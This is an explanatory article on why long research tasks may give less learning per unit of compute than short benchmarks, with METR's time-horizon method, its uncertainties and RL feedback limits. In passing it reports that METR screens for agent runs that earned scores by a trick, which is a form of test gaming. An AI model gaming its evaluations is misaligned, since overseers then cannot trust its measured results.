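# Why long research tasks may yield less per unit of compute than short benchmark tasks, and what this implies for the pace of AI progress

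## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete increasingly long tasks without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this trend with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. Many forecasts extend the trend from tasks that take hours to projects that take months. Critics of these forecasts argue that long research tasks yield less per unit of compute than short benchmark tasks do. Compute means the arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, or the chip time and money that buy them. If the critics are right, progress on research will be slower than the trend suggests.

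A company might give an AI system two different jobs. The first is to fix a program that crashes whenever a customer types a date in the wrong format. The system edits the code, runs automatic tests, reads the failures and tries again, and the tests show within minutes whether a repair works. The second job is to find a better method of training AI models in three months. The system has to choose which of a hundred plausible ideas to pursue. Each experiment ties up expensive chips for hours or days, and a disappointing result may mean that the idea is bad, that the code has a bug, or that a good idea was tested at too small a scale. After three months, the system has produced one method, which may or may not work on larger models.

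The research group Epoch AI has tested recent models on a task close to the second job. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch asked the models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Even this task was easier than the second job, because Epoch had already chosen how to measure improvement.

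### Training, running and testing a model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. These models have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training changes the parameters, which stay fixed during inference, when the model is run to produce output.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token of a large body of text from the tokens before it, and every token supplies a small correction. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the score, is called an episode. Reinforcement learning works best with a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute reliably, such as whether code passes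 its tests or whether an answer matches the known one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, says that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, such as giving models more compute while they work towards an answer. Larger pretraining runs still help, but an argument about the compute that long tasks need concentrates on reinforcement learning and on running models because recent gains came largely from these.

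An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to plan and to adapt when outcomes along the way are uncertain. Each step produces tokens, and each token uses compute, so an agent uses more compute the longer its attempt runs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Researchers define a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

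### Three meanings of yield

"Yield per unit of compute" can refer to learning, finished work or research progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel distinguishes the first two in *More open questions* (2026), where he divides the compute of the leading AI companies into pretraining, generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and inference. Generating attempts and serving customers are very similar workloads for the chips, but a model learns from its reinforcement learning attempts without doing any useful work. At inference it does useful work but currently learns nothing from it. A company can therefore ask how much a model learned per unit of training compute, and separately how many tasks it finished per unit of inference compute.

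Research progress per unit of total compute is a broader quantity, where total compute includes training, experiments and running any AI agents that help with the research. Sherburn (2026) measures one component of it in *TasteVal*, a benchmark in which models design experiments on a fixed research problem and draw conclusions from the results. A model that reaches a human expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's skill. Choosing better experiments therefore has a similar effect to having more chips.

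These yields can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a developer switches from training on one-hour tasks to training on ten-hour tasks. Each episode uses ten times as much compute and still ends in a single pass or fail, so feedback per unit of training compute falls to a tenth. In the same year, its engineers learn to run the model on a fifth of the compute, so customers get five finished tasks from the compute that used to produce one. Research progress could rise if the agents now choose better experiments, even though their training was inefficient, or fall if they complete many small experiments that nobody needed, even as the number of finished tasks increases.

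A developer also pays for training once and spreads that cost over every later use, but pays to run the model each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts this contrast and adds that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so a high running cost may not stay high. Training that yields a tenth as much learning per unit of compute can still be worth its cost if the resulting model does ten million jobs.

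### The argument in five premises

The case for slower progress has several authors, and its parts fit together as follows.

1. A longer attempt at a task uses more compute in training and returns little more feedback.
2. Longer tasks are costlier to finish, because errors accumulate.
3. Problem-finding, which means deciding what question is worth working on, has slow and ambiguous feedback, so AI systems will improve at it later than at solving problems that someone has given them.
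4. Benchmarks favour short, given, checkable tasks, so their scores overstate progress on research.
5. Further progress depends increasingly on long research work, and growth in compute will not cover the extra cost.

Therefore AI progress will be slower than benchmark trends suggest.

Premise 1 starts from the amount of information a model receives per token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that picking out one token from a model's vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so a single token of pretraining text can provide at most that much information. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens to receive a single pass-or-fail bit, and longer tasks provide even less information per token. This count is hard to dispute, but the premise depends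 on how useful each bit is, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may teach a model more than a bit about the next word in a web page.

Premise 2 is about the compute used to run a model. An agent that misreads a file in its first hour may build the rest of the day's work on the mistake, and then the failed attempt and the next one both use compute. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Neither of the first two premises implies the other. For example, a model could need a huge amount of compute to train on month-long projects but little to run on them.

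Problem-finding is hard to score. A bug-fixing agent learns within seconds whether its fix worked, but a scientist who picks a topic may wait years for a result, and even then cannot easily tell whether it came from the choice, the execution or luck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work to which developers struggle to apply reinforcement learning. As long as people pick the problems and AI systems solve them, AI's weakness at problem-finding holds back the full automation of research but does not necessarily slow research itself.

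The evidence for premise 4 comes partly from people who build and use benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. Nathan Lambert's 2025 Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes the popular benchmarks as training goals, for which companies buy new data that look practically identical to the test questions. METR tried to measure how far benchmark tasks are from real work by scoring the tasks in two of its test suites on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. According to the passage quoted in *the length of horizons*, a LessWrong post, the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between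 9 and 15. Those figures describe the original tasks, and METR's update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended ones.

Premise 4 is incomplete because benchmarks can overstate a model's ability without overstating its rate of improvement. Suppose a model needs a time horizon eight times as long for messy real research as for a tidy benchmark task of equal length. If time horizons double every six months, a factor of eight is three doublings, or eighteen months. Ability on real research would then trail benchmark scores by eighteen months but improve just as fast. The premise supports a slower pace only if that factor grows as tasks get longer.

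The argument depends most on premise 5, because rising compute requirements don't slow progress while budgets rise faster. Budget growth can be expected to slow partly because developers can shift only so much compute to reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes a hundredth of a developer's training compute, the developer can expand it tenfold by taking chips from other work. Once it takes half, reallocation can at most double it, and any further growth has to come from new chips or better methods. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, uses similar reasoning to forecast that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. For pretraining, researchers have a regular, public relation between compute and performance across many orders of magnitude. Patel (2025) points out in *Thoughts on AI progress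 (Dec 2025)* that nobody has published a well-fitting one for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Headwind, slowdown and limit

"Slower" in the conclusion can mean several things, and the premises support some of them much better than others. A headwind is anything that makes progress slower than it would otherwise be. Nobody observes how fast progress would otherwise be, so the measured pace can rise despite a headwind. For example, if learning the same amount from tasks takes twice as much compute in a year when developers quadruple their compute, models still learn twice as much as before. A measured slowdown is a drop in the observed pace, such as a longer doubling time (the time it takes the best models' time horizon to double). A permanent limit would be a level of ability that such models never pass, however much compute their developers use.

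If premises 1 to 3 are true, they establish a headwind. Establishing a slowdown also requires premise 5, with numerical estimates of how fast the compute needed rises with task length and how fast available compute and efficiency grow. Premise 4 gives a reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of progress, but it doesn't establish the true pace. It also allows the conclusion to be compatible with rapid acceleration, because research ability could be speeding up and still lag behind benchmark scores.

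Nothing in the list implies a permanent limit. The high cost of long tasks doesn't rule them out, since companies already pay very high prices for compute. Under Premise 3, problem-finding still arrives, but later, and human scientists learn this skill from feedback that is just as slow and muddled.

These distinctions matter because the measured pace late in 2026 is high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Such an estimate is evidence against a slowdown that has already happened, but much weaker evidence about whether there is a headwind. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the view that scarce compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra AI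 labour from the start, but still thinks it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

### Patel's question

The first question in Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026) is why training on longer tasks had not already slowed AI progress. He recalled two reasons for expecting a slowdown a couple of years earlier. As tasks lengthen, a model must do many days' worth of work before anyone can check whether the work is correct, so each unit of compute yields less reward signal. Developers had also already increased the compute for reinforcement learning by many factors of ten between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its later reasoning models o1 and o3, and they could not immediately repeat that increase. Progress nevertheless stayed fast, and perhaps sped up.

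Patel based his question on premise 1 and the second half of premise 5, which are central to the argument. He was not hostile to the sceptical side. A few months earlier, he had written that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

One published reply is that reinforcement learning gives few bits of information, but well-aimed ones. Another points to improvements elsewhere in the system. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that anyone can judge the true pace of AI progress.

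Someone who still accepts all five premises has two ways to answer Patel. The first is that longer tasks may already have raised the compute needed for the same amount of learning, as the argument predicts, while something else, such as more chips or better methods, more than offset the increase. In that case the drag on progress is real, and the open question is how long those gains can continue to offset it. The second is that the effect may have barely begun, because reinforcement learning started from a small share of compute and most training tasks were still short. A fall in learning per unit of training compute as tasks grew longer would support the first answer, while support for the second would have to come from records of how long the training tasks were and how much of the compute went to them. If neither kind of evidence turns up, premise 1 is the most likely to be wrong.

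## How the length of a task is measured

The argument compares tasks by length, and most published figures on length come from METR. METR chooses tasks, times skilled people on them, runs agents on the same tasks, fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures, and reads the time horizon off the curve. Other reasonable choices at these steps would give different horizons, and the differences are largest for the long tasks that the argument is about.

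### Choosing the tasks and timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced the measure, used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven engineering problems from machine learning research, each with a fixed length of eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps of a developer's work lasting between one and 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 could do little else.

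A three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on graphics chips. A program scores every answer, so the collection includes only tasks for which somebody can define success in advance.

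A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems. These count as a thousand one-hour tasks because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system does count as a long task if each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes would understand.

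To find a task's length, METR pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to do it as quickly as they can, with the same instructions the agents will get. These experts average about five years of experience. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, which add up to 2,529 hours of work. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the average excludes the failed ones. Where METR had no usable timing, a researcher estimated the length.

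The people METR times have the relevant skills but don't know the project. On a few issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. So an issue that counts as two hours long on METR's scale might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

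### The curve and the horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times, usually eight in the original work and six in METR's current practice. METR limits the tokens and time an agent may use and checks for runs in which the agent got its score by a trick. It then counts each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, a run passes if it reaches roughly the level of a competent person.

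METR plots success against the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of length takes up the same distance, and fits one curve per AI model:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the chance is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so doubling a task's length always divides the odds by 2^β. If β = 1, the odds halve whether the task grows from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

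Solving the equation for t gives the length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or a quarter. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 30 minutes. If β = 0.6, the quarter is raised to the power 1.67, which gives about a tenth, so the 80% horizon is only 12 minutes. But the model with β = 0.6 does better on long tasks. It has a predicted 30% chance of completing an eight-hour task, against 20% for the model with β = 1. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore be quite different to work with.

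Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. Extending the formula to much higher success rates would be a mistake, because the result depends heavily on β. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula puts the 99% horizon at about seven minutes if β = 1 and about 20 seconds if β = 0.6. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because a reliable estimate would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin it.

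Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon, because the curve summarizes a model's whole record with only two parameters. New successes on long tasks make the curve shallower, which can lower the 80% horizon even when the model has got no worse at short tasks.

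When fitting the horizon, METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task less weight the larger its family, so that sixteen variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated problems. To get a confidence interval, it resamples the families, tasks and runs at random thousands of times and recomputes the horizon each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not for errors in the human times.

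### From two seconds to a working week

On the original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from the spring of 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. o3 lay above the line, which they read as a possible sign that the trend had sped up in 2024.

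Kwa and colleagues also asked whether the trend depended on the tasks being tidy. They used the messiness scores described earlier to split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a messier and a less messy group. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar pace in both groups and showed no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

This is the best early evidence on whether benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress (premise 4) or only the level that models have reached, and it favours the second. If the penalty for messiness had been growing, the gap between the two groups would have widened. But even the messiest task was tidier than writing a good research paper, so the comparison applies to slightly untidy software work, and extending it to research is a guess. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend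 on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models released from 2024 onwards, it was 89 days, compared with 109.

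Some of that apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks rather than from the models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Still, the estimated doubling time since 2024 is under four months with either set of tasks, so the faster recent trend doesn't depend on the change.

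The next jump surprised people who follow the measure closely. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March, and that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The table compares that model with earlier ones. Its first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026, and the last is the estimate Cotra quotes.

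| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

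By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the collection had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced a new suite on 20 November 2026. The suite included much longer tasks and a few tests of judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the judgement tests than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

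A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1. The longer tasks therefore support the faster trend that METR had already found, but they don't show a further acceleration. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold under the original estimate of seven months.

Faisal gives no confidence interval for the estimate of a working week. The new suite's longer tasks should have reduced the ceiling effect that made Opus 4.6's interval so wide, but most of the suite's human times are estimates. It seems safer to read "about a week" as "probably days, possibly weeks" than as 40 hours.

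Forecasts are even less certain. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and forecast a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in mid-2027. METR prefers an exponential trend because, for models up to March 2025, it fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable trends fit the later Time Horizon 1.1 results equally well and give very different forecasts.

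### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Estimating a model's 50% horizon from a fitted curve requires tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data on where it usually fails, and the estimated horizon depends on a slope set largely by shorter tasks.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry showed that a strictly better record can produce a shorter 50% horizon. He changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so when a strong model occasionally fails one, the whole curve has to be flatter to fit the data. A flatter curve drops to one half at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the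 curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried about ten other ways to draw the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's own curve, changed so that all models share a single slope, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too flat and inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. All of these shifts fall inside the published confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are wide.

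The small number of long tasks is a bigger problem. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and when Barry removed them, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Most models' horizons barely changed. Nearly all of the drop came from the handful of RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does seem unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem in RE-Bench. Barry attributes the drop to the noise that comes with having few tasks. If he is right, a model can gain several hours of measured horizon because it happens to be good at five problems.

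METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in the older, smaller collection. Long tasks are hard to time because a single timing of a 20-hour task costs half a week of an expert's pay, and about half the attempts on the original HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed.

Barry used the tasks that several people completed to estimate that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. They are probably shorter than METR thinks, which means the best models' horizons probably are too. Barry's attempt to correct for this cut those horizons by about 30%, but the correction could be anything from nothing to 60%.

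Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that, but METR's average includes only the people who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, November 2026) repeated the analysis with the failures taken into account, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast, or all unusually slow, by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

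The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is to be expected, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the time from one doubling to the next stays the same. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single point on it for a similar reason, since an unusually easy sample of tasks raises all the models' horizons together.

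Only an error that varies with task length can distort the doubling time. Suppose METR overestimated the length of tasks above eight hours by a factor of two and got the shorter ones right. As models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their horizons would appear to double one extra time, which equals 3.6 months of progress at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which public data can't confirm or rule out. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and real progress would be faster than measured.

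Something similar may explain why the original paper found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of issues from public software projects. That is about half the 143 days it found for recent models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for the easy tasks, which would make the range of task lengths look wider than it is and progress look faster.

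The argument about compute depends more on the doubling time than on the absolute horizon, and the doubling time is also the more reliable number. The absolute horizon matters for judging how close models are to completing projects that take months, and an error of a factor of two or three in either direction is quite possible.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from the same table of right and wrong answers. A task's estimated difficulty then depends mainly on how the AI models did on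 it, and can be compared with the time people need.

They let difficulty follow any curve that never falls as human time increases, with one curve shared by all 26 models. In their fuller version, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family can resemble each other. Both versions predicted successes and failures on task families left out of the fit better than the shared-slope curve that did best in Barry's tests.

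Across most of the range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to METR's assumption, but tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for an AI model than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

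The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moves some of their horizons outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their direct estimates of each model's ability to fit on METR's plot, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore measure a model's ability well even where they are poor estimates of how long a task it can do.

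The same thing could happen with longer tasks, where it would matter more. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight-line relationship should continue past 30 hours. If two-week tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than two-day tasks, perhaps because they involve more of the same kind of work, horizons could grow quickly while models improved only a little. If difficulty instead rises steeply, because a two-week task needs judgement that a two-day task doesn't, models would have to improve faster and faster just to keep the doubling time constant. The horizon alone doesn't measure how much models must improve for each doubling.

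### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon of a week refers to tasks that would take a person a week, not to how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can safely run without supervision. An agent might run for days on a task that a person would finish in an afternoon, or go wrong in its first ten minutes.

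The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, not a model's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of a little over two hours when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way, where independent chances would have produced about 60%. Many failures are repeatable, so running an agent again often won't get the task done.

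A horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can automate. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that would take a newly hired contractor eight hours. An experienced employee draws on years of knowledge about the project and spends much of the day on other things, such as coordinating with colleagues and deciding what needs doing. METR's follow-up work found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its own employees give them than on METR's original suite.

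Outside software, human time may not be the right scale. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. It also found that the time people needed for video-understanding tasks hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study of thousands of workers' evaluations that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of jobs. Where the relationship is weak, a fit still produces a horizon in hours, but a task's length doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it.

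## Why long tasks give less to learn from per unit of training compute

Premise 1 is that longer training tasks give less feedback per unit of compute, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit no matter how long the attempt takes. People disagree about how much of this loss developers can avoid and whether bits are a good measure of learning.

### One bit per attempt

The information in a score depends on how predictable the score is. If a model passes a task with probability p, each attempt provides on average

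H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because a failure that was 99% certain adds almost nothing. A success rate of 99% also gives 0.08 bits. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that this is a problem for developers who want to turn a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one.

Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens on a task that takes a person five minutes, and its token use grows in proportion to the task's length. A fifty-hour task is 600 times as long, so it takes 6 million tokens.

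| Training task | Tokens per attempt | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, 50% success | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Fifty hours, 50% success | 6 million | 1 | 0.17 |
| Fifty hours, 1% success | 6 million | 0.08 | 0.013 |

These token counts are invented but not unreasonably high. Ord reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem. He guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take people an hour and a half, over five times what the example assumes.

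Ord's limit of 16 bits per token of pretraining text falls to about 3 bits later in training, when the model can predict most of the text. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4's parameters can store about 30 trillion bits and that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also comes to about 3 bits per token. At that rate, a million tokens of late pretraining would provide about 3 million bits, compared with about one bit for a million tokens of work on an hour-long task.

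The gap in chip time is even wider. During pretraining, chips process a whole passage of text at once, but during reinforcement learning the model writes its attempt one token at a time. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that memory speed limits this kind of generation, so each token takes more chip time.

### Rare successes, unclear credit and slow attempts

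Many developers train with a method called GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and learn from the differences between the scores. If every attempt fails, the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. With a 1% success rate, a group of 16 attempts fails entirely 85% of the time, and each failed group in the example uses 96 million tokens. One success on the fifty-hour task takes 600 million tokens on average, compared with 12 million if half the attempts succeed. Groups can also be much larger than 16. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts them at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

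Even a successful attempt doesn't show which of its steps mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *AgentOPSD* (2026) explains that standard GRPO spreads the score evenly over all the steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that training therefore rewards useless steps in successful attempts and discourages useful steps in failed ones. For example, an agent might search the same folder ten times, fix a difficult bug at step 150 and make a typing error at step 199. If the error makes the attempt fail, training discourages the bug fix as much as the error. If the agent avoids the error and passes, training encourages the ten searches.

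Over enough attempts these mistakes average out, because useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures. Longer tasks probably need more attempts, but nobody has a general rule for how many more. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, says that the noise depends on how the steps are related, what the score is compared with and which attempts the model tends to make, so it is not a fixed multiple of the task's length. The survey also cites an experiment in which agents scored only at the end settled into safe, repetitive behaviour.

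Long attempts also take more calendar time. Each update to the model should use attempts by the current version, so updates have to wait for attempts to finish. If an attempt takes five minutes, a developer can fit about 26,000 consecutive updates into 90 days. The number falls to 360 if an attempt takes six hours, and to six if it takes two weeks. *KLong* (2026), a project to train agents for extremely long tasks, has already run reinforcement learning with attempts of two, four and six hours. Some published runs on maths problems take only a few hundred updates, so training on six-hour attempts is feasible, but two-week attempts would need a different approach.

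Running more attempts in parallel doesn't fully solve this. Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of comments on AI, that slow attempts lead to larger batches and fewer training steps in a few months. A developer could instead keep updating the model while long attempts are running, but those attempts would then come from an outdated version. Millidge notes that even moderately outdated attempts can make a language model's training stall or become unstable.

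### Ord's reading of OpenAI's training curves

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated the return on reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025. The chart for o1 has two panels showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One panel plots the score against training compute, and the other plots it against the compute used while answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover roughly a factor of 100.

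Using 100 times more compute while answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added about half as many points. At half the rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. This roughly matches the later curve for o3, where going from 26% to 88% took about 10,000 times more compute.

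The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to the slope because it comes from extending a line on a logarithmic axis. If a 100-fold increase in compute raises the score from 33% to 66%, the same slope implies an increase of about 4,000-fold for the whole climb. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI left the numbers off the axes and that the charts have few data points. It also cites a newer training recipe, ScaleRL, with more than twice the slope of standard GRPO, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would reduce the factor from 10,000 to 100.

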